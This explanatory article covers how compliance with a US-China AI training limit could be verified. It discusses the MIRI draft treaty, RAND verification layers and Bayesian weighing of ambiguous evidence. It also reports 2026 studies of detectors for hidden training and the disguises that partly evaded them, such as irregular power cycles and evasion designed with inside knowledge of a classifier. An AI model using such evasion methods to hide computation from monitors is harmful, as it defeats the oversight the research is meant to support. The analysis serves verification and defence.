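# Why Evidence of Cheating on an AI Restraint Agreement Would Be Ambiguous

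## What an AI restraint agreement would limit and who would check it

An AI restraint agreement would limit how states develop or use advanced artificial intelligence. No such written agreement binds the United States and China, the two countries that lead the field, though researchers have drafted possible versions. The case for one resembles the case for arms control. Each side might accept a limit it would never accept alone if it could tell whether the other side was complying.

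It would be difficult to tell whether a country was cheating on an AI restraint agreement. Chips go missing because of smuggling or sloppy bookkeeping. A rival's models may improve sharply after a secret training run, or after a clever idea that didn't require one. So much of the evidence would be ambiguous because of how developers build AI models and which part of that work an agreement could limit.

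### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and it can have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is the calculation that sets the weights. In outline, a language model's weights start at random values. The computer feeds in a stretch of text, calculates the model's guess at the next word and compares it with the actual word. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. After trillions of words, the guesses are good enough to be useful. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions, which leaves the weights unchanged.

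Both jobs consist of the same kind of arithmetic, and the usual unit for the total amount, the compute, is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers have a rule of thumb for it. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference takes about two per weight for every token that passes through the model. So a model with 70 billion weights and a training text of 2.4 trillion tokens needs

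6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to produce one answer of a thousand tokens. Seven billion such answers take as much computation as the whole training run, and a service with a hundred million users who each want two or three answers a day produces that many in a month.

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of these operations side by side. Stocks of AI chips are commonly measured in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips, made by the American company Nvidia, that would have the same total computing power. A data centre houses AI chips, often by the thousand, and supplies the electricity, the cooling and the fast cabling that lets them work on one problem together. The operator, meaning whoever runs the chips, can switch from training a model to serving one with little change to the building.

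### Why the limit falls on compute

Governments worry about what AI systems can do, and a treaty could in principle limit that directly, for example by forbidding any model that can help someone design a biological weapon. But a tester can measure an ability only once the model exists, and only if its owner hands the model over. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, adds that nobody knows at what scale of training dangerous abilities will appear. It therefore limits the size of training runs, and deliberately sets the limit low.

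Compute is also easier to track than ability. The most advanced models require thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a concentrated supply chain, so a state can try to count them.

However, compute is only a proxy for danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mainly from the American research institute RAND, point out that a verifier (the rival state or international body checking compliance) could establish that a model stayed under some number of operations and still not know whether the rule had dealt with the danger. The compute needed for a given level of ability also falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from earlier research that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a little over four years of progress would let a developer do with 10²² FLOP what once took 10²⁴. A single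 invention can cause a faster drop. According to the same research, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own.

### The MIRI draft as an example

The MIRI draft puts numbers on these ideas. It has a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. Its main rules on hardware are these:

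- Nobody may carry out a new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs the approval of coalition authorities, who also monitor it. Smaller runs are free.
- Nobody may keep a concentration of chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

Existing models could stay in use, but the compute limit for training new ones is low. It would be illegal to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model from the same year that took about 5 × 10²⁴.

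The 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters keeps anyone outside the monitored sites far from a forbidden run, but it does much less to prevent smaller runs that need approval. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a real run might get 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would need five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP of a forbidden run, while a thousand would need a month. But the same 16 chips would pass 10²² FLOP, where the approval requirement begins, in about 18 days. Someone with a legal cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without anyone monitoring the chips.

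The rules also require different kinds of proof. To show a breach of the ceiling, a verifier has to know what a set of chips calculated and how much, whereas for the cluster rule it only has to find the chips. A room with 200 unmonitored H100s is a violation even if they have never trained anything. This makes a breach easier to establish, but the rule also covers a university department that forgot to file a form. Finding the chips also doesn't show whether hidden training took place. Hidden training is training that an operator conceals although the agreement forbids it or requires its declaration. It is harder still to decide how to count a cluster whose chips sit in several buildings.

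The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would make any compute limit less effective over time. Inspectors would check that approved medium-sized runs use only permitted methods, and would treat an unfamiliar algorithm as evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think the research restrictions are manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. These restrictions would probably produce the most ambiguous evidence of any part of the draft, because people can develop ideas without a large facility that inspectors could find.

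### Who would check, and with what

The United States and China would do much of the checking themselves. They would be the first members of the council that governs the MIRI agreement, and the draft lets each of them verify compliance independently, alongside the coalition's inspectors. The draft assumes that each country will believe the other is hiding chips.

In Baker and colleagues' framing, a verifier must find out whether the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the operator claims, and whether there are undeclared uses, either inside known data centres or at unreported sites. Verification tools differ mostly in how much cooperation they need from the host state, the state where the chips are located.

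Some ways of checking compliance need no cooperation from the state being checked. For decades, states have photographed large buildings by satellite, estimated power consumption, traced chip sales, recruited sources and intercepted communications. A photograph or a power estimate can show that a building is full of busy computers, but not what they are being used for. Baker and colleagues rate satellite images and public information as supplements only. They give national intelligence more weight, but note that third parties find it hard to verify, so a government may be sure of a violation and unable to persuade anyone else.

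Other methods need access to sites or people. Inspectors can visit declared facilities, or demand entry to a suspicious one, which is called a challenge inspection in arms control. They can interview staff, and whistleblower programmes can give employees a protected way to report violations. Scher and colleagues would begin with continuous physical access to the chips, because they think robust checking probably needs it until better technology arrives. Interviews and whistleblowing need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about the cheating, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

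Another way to check compliance is with devices on or next to the hardware. A chip can keep a protected log of its own activity. A network tap can copy the data that passes between chips so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work. Power meters and similar sensors can estimate the total amount of computation. Trusted chips can then repeat samples of the declared work to check whether the declarations are accurate and account for that total. These tools check what the chips did more directly than the others, but they are also the least developed, and the owner of an untracked chip can decline to install the update that would turn on the monitoring.

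Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers, three technical and three based on people and intelligence, but that the technical layers will probably be open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could make it insufficient. Both conclusions rest on informed judgement rather than tests. Baker and colleagues' RAND paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been through formal peer review. The two papers also assess different tasks. The RAND paper concerns thousands of chips running for months, so its guarded optimism does not extend to twenty chips in a basement.

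### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

When evidence is ambiguous, it helps to separate three stages that people often lump together as "verification". Monitoring is the collection of signs, such as meter readings, serial numbers and testimony. Verification is the judgement, from those signs, of whether a party has complied. Enforcement is what the other parties then do about it. For example, recording a week of unusually high power use is monitoring. Deciding whether hidden training or a rush of customers caused it is verification, and a more accurate meter may not help with that decision.

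A treaty can leave less to the verifier's judgement by making non-cooperation an offence. Baker and colleagues note that a state's refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a procedural violation in itself. The verifier then needs to show only that the state refused, though a state can have honest reasons for refusing, such as protecting military secrets.

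Enforcement in the MIRI draft starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate to other means of disrupting a project. The draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can go on using today's AI, but it acknowledges the risk that a state that decided to break out openly might move fast and leave the others little time to stop it. The speed of a breakout affects how much proof a verifier can wait for. If a breakout takes a year, the verifier can wait for a second inspection, but if it takes two months, the verifier may have to act on the first odd reading. A device that reports on a chip could also be built to switch it off, which would combine verification with enforcement. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action through such devices.

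### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments are a long way from such an agreement. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither arrangement limits training, chips or research. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which nearly match. The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term, and places the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text says "in" November.

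The channel does not yet have a public definition of an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. A verifier would face the same problem on a larger scale.

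China's Commerce Ministry counts the first round of the AI dialogue as already held, as part of the September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date both sides had confirmed for the next round. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day, or with what result. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), expected the two sides to compare practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Even a productive session on that agenda would not set a limit for anyone to check.

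The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that no details followed about their content or timing. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026) reports that he had told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI.

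The closest thing to a restraint so far is an oral agreement between the two presidents, who Bessent said had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments have not decided which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

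## What must be proved, and how much a piece of evidence proves

Suppose the United States and China did sign a limit on training, and one of them later accused the other of breaking it. To back up the accusation, a verifier might have to answer five questions:

- Did something happen? (detection)
- What was it? (classification)
- Does the text of the agreement forbid it? (interpretation)
- What produced the observed result, such as a sudden improvement in a rival's models? (explanation)
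- Who did it, and which state, if any, answers for it? (attribution)

Strong evidence on one question may not help answer the next, and the doubts accumulate. If a case depends on all five answers, and a verifier is 90 per cent sure of each one given that the earlier ones are right, the verifier can be only 59 per cent sure of the whole case (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

### Strong on one question, silent on the next

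In a current dispute over nuclear testing, detecting an event is easier than classifying it. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect such tests. On 6 February the CTBTO (2026) announced that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, listed three possible explanations: the explosion was too small for the network to detect, the analysts missed it, or there was no explosion.

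On 17 February, after being asked about a specific time, the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. They were too weak for the organisation to assess their cause with confidence. But according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, US official Christopher Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the cause was anything but an explosion, while China's embassy called the allegation "entirely unfounded".

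The same gap exists in AI monitoring. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a detector for a meter on a data centre's power supply. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. The detector looks for this cycle. But a computer that went through every step of training and then threw away the new weights would draw power in exactly the same way. Even if the meter readings left no doubt about the cycle, they would not prove that anyone had trained a model.

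Interpretation can remain open even when everyone agrees on the facts. In September 2026, the US government set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The test ban did not cover this explosion because it was not nuclear. In a statement published by the CTBTO (2019), a group of senior advisers maintains that all signatories share a "zero-yield" reading of the treaty, so even a tiny nuclear test explosion would break it. The text of an AI agreement could easily be vaguer. The MIRI team that drafted the agreement described earlier admits that it does not yet have a good working definition of the research it wants to restrict. Without one, two governments could agree on what a scientist did and still disagree about whether it was a violation.

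When the evidence is a result and nobody has observed the activity behind it, the result still has to be explained. If a Chinese company released a model far better than its last one, anyone could run the model and confirm the improvement. A forbidden training run could have caused it, but so could a more efficient algorithm or training on the outputs of an American model, and the test scores might look the same in each case.

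A verifier can also prove that a forbidden run took place without knowing who was responsible. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) considers two kinds of evader: a customer who rents chips and deceives the data centre's owner, and an owner who deceives an outside regulator. A monitoring device on the chip could give the same readings in both cases. The culprit might also have no ties to any government. One reader of the MIRI team's defence of its draft asked how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from running its own project.

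### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

No test for violations is perfect, so a verifier needs to know how often the test errs in each direction. The detection rate is the share of real violations that the test flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Dividing the detection rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is how many times as probable a flag is if there was a violation as if there was none.

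Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not help distinguish cheating from compliance, however precise it is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a few operations that each use a lot of energy can draw exactly the same power as many that each use little. If an honest workload and a dishonest one produce identical power readings, even a perfect meter's reading has a likelihood ratio of 1.

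Bayes' rule combines the likelihood ratio with what the verifier believed beforehand. It is simplest with odds. A chance of one in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999, and a chance of one half is odds of 1 to 1. The rule is

odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

In symbols, with V for a violation, N for no violation and E for the evidence,

P(V | E) / P(N | E) = [P(V) / P(N)] × [P(E | V) / P(E | N)].

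This follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(V | E) equals P(V) × P(E | V) / P(E), and P(N | E) equals P(N) × P(E | N) / P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E).

When people weigh evidence, they often ignore how likely the claim was beforehand. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* gives the example of an HIV test that always detects the virus and gives a false positive for 0.2 per cent of uninfected people. If one person in 1,000 has the virus, testing 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about two false ones, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive has about a one-in-three chance of having it. Someone who ignored how rare the virus is might wrongly put that chance at 99.8 per cent.

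### What a flag is worth

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes readings from a chip once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, and estimates whether the chip is training a model. In what they present as a baseline without disguise, it flagged 98.9 per cent of training and 3.06 per cent of other work. The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore about 32. (The baseline covers 1,396 of the study's 1,404 runs, so it seems to include disguised training too, and the rate for undisguised training may be higher still.)

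Suppose a group of data centres has permission only for inference, so that any training there is a violation, and that one workload in 1,000 breaks this rule. The rate is only illustrative, since nobody knows how often states would cheat. Among 100,000 workloads, the classifier would flag 99 of the 100 violations and about 3,057 of the 99,900 innocent workloads. Only 99 of the 3,156 flagged workloads, or about 3 per cent, would be violations.

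In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, 97.4 per cent of the same classifier's flags were correct, because the mix of workloads was different. Training made up 867 of the 1,404 runs, which left few innocent runs to cause false alarms. A government that saw only the 97.4 per cent figure might make an accusation that was almost certainly false.

If a test catches nearly every violation and its false-alarm rate equals the share of cases that are violations, about half of its flags are correct. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) makes a similar point about mass surveillance, where most of the people a system flags are innocent if targets are much rarer than false alarms. DNA matching can avoid this problem because its likelihood ratio may be around a trillion, enough to outweigh prior odds of one in a million. Tests for hidden training have far lower likelihood ratios.

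Some evidence has a likelihood ratio higher than 32. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a detector that monitored a data centre's power use for a day caught at least 87 per cent of training runs that used the most effective disguise they tried, with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1 per cent. At 87 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 870, so if one case in 1,000 is a violation, an alarm raises the probability of a violation to about 47 per cent.

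The 47 per cent figure is uncertain because it depends on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to estimate. Kimpson and colleagues counted three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days, a rate of 0.15 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.44). The chance that an alarm meant a violation would be 64 per cent at the low end of that interval and 17 per cent at the high end. A verifier would need records of thousands of innocent days to narrow this range, and would have none at the start of a new agreement. Real data centres may also run innocent workloads that the simulation left out.

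A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. The classifier's flag raises the suspicion to 3 per cent, about 31 times its original level, which may justify a closer look at that workload. The verifier can also move the classifier's threshold to catch more violations with more false alarms, or to have fewer false alarms but miss more violations. The standard of proof the parties have chosen determines whether a 47 per cent chance justifies an inspection, a sanction or nothing.

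### What a clean reading is worth

A reading with no flag is evidence too, and the same rule applies. Its likelihood ratio is the share of violations that the test misses divided by the share of innocent cases that it correctly passes. For the classifier without disguise, this is

(1 − 0.989) / (1 − 0.0306) ≈ 0.0113,

so a clean reading cuts the odds of a violation about 88-fold. A verifier who began with a 20 per cent suspicion would end with about 0.3 per cent.

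However, a state that was breaking the agreement would have a strong reason to disguise the work. Rahman and Tajdari designed the most effective disguise in their study knowing how the classifier worked, and it reduced detection to 42.6 per cent. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, the likelihood ratio of a clean reading becomes 0.574 / 0.9694, or about 0.59. A clean reading then lowers the odds that the state is cheating by about 41 per cent, so the 20 per cent suspicion drops only to about 13 per cent.

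The verifier won't know in advance which case applies. Suppose it thinks half of all violators would use the hardest disguise and half would use none. The average detection rate would then be about 71 per cent, and a clean reading would cut the odds of a violation a little more than threefold. The 88-fold figure was much higher because it assumed that a violator wouldn't try to hide.

A clean seismic record has the same weakness. The CTBTO's network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, but the organisation rates it only for explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A lack of detections is good evidence against a large explosion but much weaker evidence against a small one. Yeaw alleges that China disguised its test by setting off the device in a large underground chamber, which weakens the shock waves in the surrounding rock. If so, the record would look quiet whether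 or not China had respected the ban.

### When a second piece of evidence adds little

Repeating a weak test can make up for its weakness if its errors are independent from one run to the next. Three flags on one workload would then have a combined likelihood ratio of 32 × 32 × 32, or more than 30,000, which would raise a one-in-1,000 suspicion to a 97 per cent chance of a violation.

This multiplication is valid only if one false alarm from an innocent workload doesn't make another from the same workload more likely. Usually it makes another much more likely, because the cause is still there. If customers' requests arrive in regular pulses and the classifier mistakes the pulses for training, it will probably do so again 30 seconds later. If an innocent workload and a guilty one are both certain to set off the next flag, that flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.

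A detector that misses a violation once is also likely to miss it again. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, and 13 per cent of the runs still escaped detection after a full day. If the day's 288 readings were independent, about 78 would be flagged, compared with about three false alarms at an innocent data centre, and almost no run would escape. But each run kept the same underlying rhythm throughout, and at some rhythms the detector flagged only 1 to 7 per cent of readings, so watching for longer mostly repeated the same miss.

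A different kind of test can help more, but only if the two tests err for unrelated reasons. Suppose a workload sets off both the chip classifier and the power meter, with likelihood ratios of 32 and 870. If their errors are unrelated, the ratios multiply to about 28,000, and a one-in-1,000 chance of cheating rises to about 97 per cent. But if every innocent workload that sets off the meter also sets off the classifier, the classifier's flag adds nothing, and the chance stays at about 47 per cent, the same as with the meter alone.

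These two tests probably fall in between, since both use power draw. Kimpson and colleagues found a severe case of shared error when they applied three decision rules to the same simulated power readings. They tried five workloads that were not training, including the run that throws away its new weights and a stream of requests at regular intervals. Each rule classed every one of these workloads as training at least 97 per cent of the time. A government that reported three such analyses in agreement would have had only one piece of evidence.

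Hiding work from one instrument can make it more visible to another. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests on a desktop computer, several disguises kept the main processor busy, which showed up on a meter at the wall socket but not in the graphics chip's own readings. With these disguises, the machine used 180 to 230 watts beyond what the graphics chip drew, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work.

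Human testimony can be even more independent. A whistleblower may lie or misunderstand, but seldom because of a faulty power reading. The testimony loses much of its extra value if the whistleblower was only repeating what they had heard about the alarm.

Statisticians can include such connections in the calculation with a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which others. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) applies one to an inspection in which one state checks whether another state's object is a nuclear weapon. The model includes how tampering with the equipment would affect the result, but its probabilities for the plutonium measurements are assumed rather than taken from real weapons. Anyone verifying an AI agreement would also have to assume many of the inputs, including how likely the other state was to cheat before considering the evidence.

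### Why rivals can disagree in good faith

Governments will start with different levels of suspicion. In defending the draft agreement, the MIRI team says it thinks monitoring would find most existing chips and nearly all new ones. They are more optimistic than critics who commonly object that China always breaks its word and would start a covert project without being caught. But they guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. A government that believes the higher figure has more reason to fear a hidden project than one that believes the lower figure, even before either has seen any evidence of cheating.

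The table applies Bayes' rule to three starting beliefs, using the rates from the two tests above.

| Chance of a violation before the evidence | After a classifier flag | After a power-meter alarm | After a clean classifier reading, no disguise | After a clean classifier reading, hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 47% | 0.001% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 63% | 98% | 0.06% | 3% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 1% | 37% |

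After the same classifier flag, a trusting government would think a violation very unlikely, while a suspicious one would be nearly certain of it, and both would have calculated correctly. The suspicious government, which started at 50 per cent, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to become 95 per cent sure. The trusting one, which started at 0.1 per cent, needs a ratio of about 19,000.

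They can also disagree about the likelihood ratio itself. A government that expects a cheat to use the disguise that is hardest to detect will find a clean reading much less reassuring than a government that expects no disguise. Some of the evidence may also be secret. Yeaw said he had looked at additional data on the June 2020 event, so his certainty may have rested on more than the CTBTO had described in public.

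The accused government may know whether it broke the agreement. If it knows it is innocent, the other side's confidence will look like a pretext. China's embassy called the nuclear allegation an attempt to "fabricate excuses" for new American tests. A guilty government could give the same answer, so the accuser can learn very little from the denial alone.

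## Telling training from inference on the same chips

What a verifier can learn from a monitoring device's flag depends on the physical difference that triggers it. Training includes steps that inference lacks, and those steps change how much power the chips draw, how much memory they use and what data they send one another. In 2026, three research teams tested how well a verifier could detect these changes, even when the operator tries to hide them.

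### What the chips do in one step of training

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. A forward pass is one run through the whole stack, and inference consists entirely of forward passes. Each pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, hence the rule of thumb of two operations.

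Inference has two phases. The model first reads the user's prompt, and because all the tokens are already available, the chip can process them together. This keeps its arithmetic units busy and its power draw high. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip fetches the weights from memory again for each new token. The arithmetic units are idle for much of that time, so the chip usually draws less power.

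A training step also starts with a forward pass, after which the computer measures the error, L, in the model's guesses. Next comes the backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how L would change if each weight changed slightly. Suppose a layer with weights W turned the input x into the output y = Wx, and the computer already knows ∂L/∂y, the effect of that output on the error. It then calculates two products:

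- ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y) xᵀ, the gradient, which shows how to adjust this layer's weights
- ∂L/∂x = Wᵀ (∂L/∂y), which the computer needs for the same calculation one layer earlier

Each of the two products takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass through that layer, so the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. Training therefore requires six operations per weight and token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass.

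The last step updates the weights. It involves little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing in memory, so the power draw dips briefly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this step made training stand out more than any other step did in its measurements.

Chips that train a model together each work on their own share of the text, so they must also combine their gradients before each update, and the slowest chip holds up the rest. During this exchange, network traffic surges and power draw falls. In the published measurements behind Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, calculation takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each once-a-second training cycle, and power drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange.

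Training also needs more memory than inference. The chips have to keep each layer's input after the forward pass because the backward pass uses it. They also have to store the gradients and running averages of past gradients. In a common setup, training takes 16 bytes per weight, not counting the stored inputs, and inference takes two bytes per weight to hold the model. A model with 70 billion weights then needs at least 1,120 gigabytes for training, but about 140 to load for inference.

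These differences are easy to overstate. Training on a text takes three times as much computation as running the model over the same text, and Rahman and Tajdari describe this as a physical constraint that no evader can escape. They are right about the computation per token, but a power meter doesn't measure the number of tokens, and inference on three billion tokens takes as many operations as training on one billion.

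A single snapshot of a chip's activity can't reliably distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training setups and compared each one's ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic with that of real training. In 101 of them (35 per cent), the ratio fell within the training range. Some prompt-reading setups matched training almost exactly. A detector therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

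### Reading the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reads nine counters built into Nvidia's chips once a second, including two that measure traffic between the chip and the rest of the computer. Software can read the counters without slowing the work down. The 1,404 runs covered nine chip models, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200, which Nvidia makes for data centres. The classifier takes a vote among 400 decision trees. It first separates AI work from other jobs, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, and then training from inference.

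The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99 per cent even when Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a chip model they had left out of the examples.

Over five rounds, the researchers invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. The 20 families of disguise included changing how busy the chip appeared, using less memory, imitating other software, mixing training with inference and dividing the work among several chips. In the first round, a classifier that had not been trained on any disguises detected between 6 and 96 per cent of the hidden training, depending on the method. After retraining on examples of every disguise, it detected all of them.

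A real verifier can't count on having examples of the disguise it faces. To imitate this, Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier with one family left out and tested it on that family. It averaged 95.2 per cent across ordinary disguises. For two families they let the evader study the classifier's inner workings first, and detection fell to 87 per cent for one and 43 per cent for the other. Including those two, the average was 92.2 per cent. (Gargiulo and Kulp's paper gives this average as 98.2 per cent, which is actually the overall accuracy.)

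The classifier did better when several chips trained together, catching at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training, including with families it hadn't been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the traffic between chips, which an evader also has to disguise. This is encouraging for a verifier, since a forbidden run would need many chips. However, they tested at most eight chips at once, all in one machine, whereas a large run connects thousands of machines over a different kind of network.

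### Measuring the current outside the chip

An operator who controls the software might falsify the chip's counters, so Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200, another Nvidia data-centre chip. The probe measures the current's magnetic field about ten million times a second. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 other types of workload. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even though the AI models in the test were not in its training data.

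Most of the useful signal was in fairly slow changes in the current. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent with the data reduced to 38,000 readings a second, so a cheaper probe might be enough.

Another 680 recordings contained training that Gargiulo and Kulp had disguised in one of four ways. The classifier detected at least 99 per cent of three kinds, even when it had been trained only on the others. The fourth kind hid very small updates among large amounts of inference, and detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that checks for the brief dip during an update, which raised detection to at least 98 per cent. However, they designed the rule after seeing this disguise, so the result shows that a verifier can adapt to a known method but is weaker evidence that it could detect an unknown one.

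The study's inference recordings also covered only models reading prompts, not writing answers. Reading prompts resembles the forward pass in training, which made the test harder in that respect. But a commercial chatbot spends much of its time writing answers, and the study can't show how often that would be mistaken for training.

### Following a rhythm in a facility's power

A verifier may not be allowed near individual chips, so Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector for a meter on the whole facility's power supply and tested it on simulated readings. The training cycle is hard to track because its speed varies, for example when a chip overheats and slows the others down.

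They borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. The program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame j and frequency k it calculates a contrast C, the logarithm of how strongly the power oscillates at that frequency compared with the frame's median. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score,

V = (1/36) × max [ Σ C(j, kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ].

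The second sum deducts a point for each sixteenth of a cycle per second that the path moves up or down in frequency. A real rhythm can drift and still score well because it stays strong along a smooth path. Random fluctuations from inference might be strong in one frame, but the path would have to jump in frequency, losing points, to reach the next strong fluctuation.

The program caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training when its threshold was set to give false alarms for 1 per cent of innocent five-minute traces. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately.

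The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading can average the power over no more than half a second. Averaging over a whole second largely hides a cycle that takes about a second, and it reduced detection to 32 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can work with one reading a second because it also uses several other kinds of data about each chip.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight types of disguise at 46 settings in total, and the program detected at least 95 per cent of training in 43 of them. Only extremely irregular cycles hid a large share of the traces. The most effective version of this disguise, which they tested separately, let 13 per cent of runs escape a full day of monitoring.

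| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Counters inside each chip | Probe on one chip's power cable | Simulated meter on a facility's power supply |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million | 20, though 2 can be enough |
| Data | 1,404 runs, up to eight chips at once | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | Simulated traces, 200 of each class in the main tests |
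| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of undisguised training caught, with 1% false alarms |
| Disguised training | 92.2% caught on average for unseen families, 43% and 87% for the two designed with inside knowledge of the classifier | At least 99% caught for three unseen types, 48–88% for the fourth | At least 87% of the best-disguised runs caught within a day, with 0.1% false alarms |
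| Cost of disguise | Not measured | 28–69% of training speed | 93–267% more compute for the same result |
| Important gap | Services with many users | Inference that writes answers | Measurements from a real facility |

The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the three methods, because accuracy depends on the mix of workloads in the test and each team chose its own disguises. The facility meter's task was also easier in one respect, since it only required detecting one large training run somewhere in the building.

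### What disguise costs the operator

If hiding a training run greatly increases the time or compute it needs, a state may decide that cheating isn't worth it. The two measurements of this overhead use different units but are easy to convert. A disguise that cuts training speed by 28 per cent makes the run 1 / (1 − 0.28) ≈ 1.4 times as long, and one that cuts it by 69 per cent makes the run about 3.2 times as long. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, the chips kept working at full speed but the model learned less from the same text, so the operator needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to get the same result.

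A verifier should worry about the low end of that last range, because the disguise that needed less extra compute also worked better. The version that used 93 per cent more compute hid 73 per cent of five-minute traces, while the one that used 267 per cent more hid 55 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the better disguise's extra compute to 81 per cent by adjusting other training settings to suit it.

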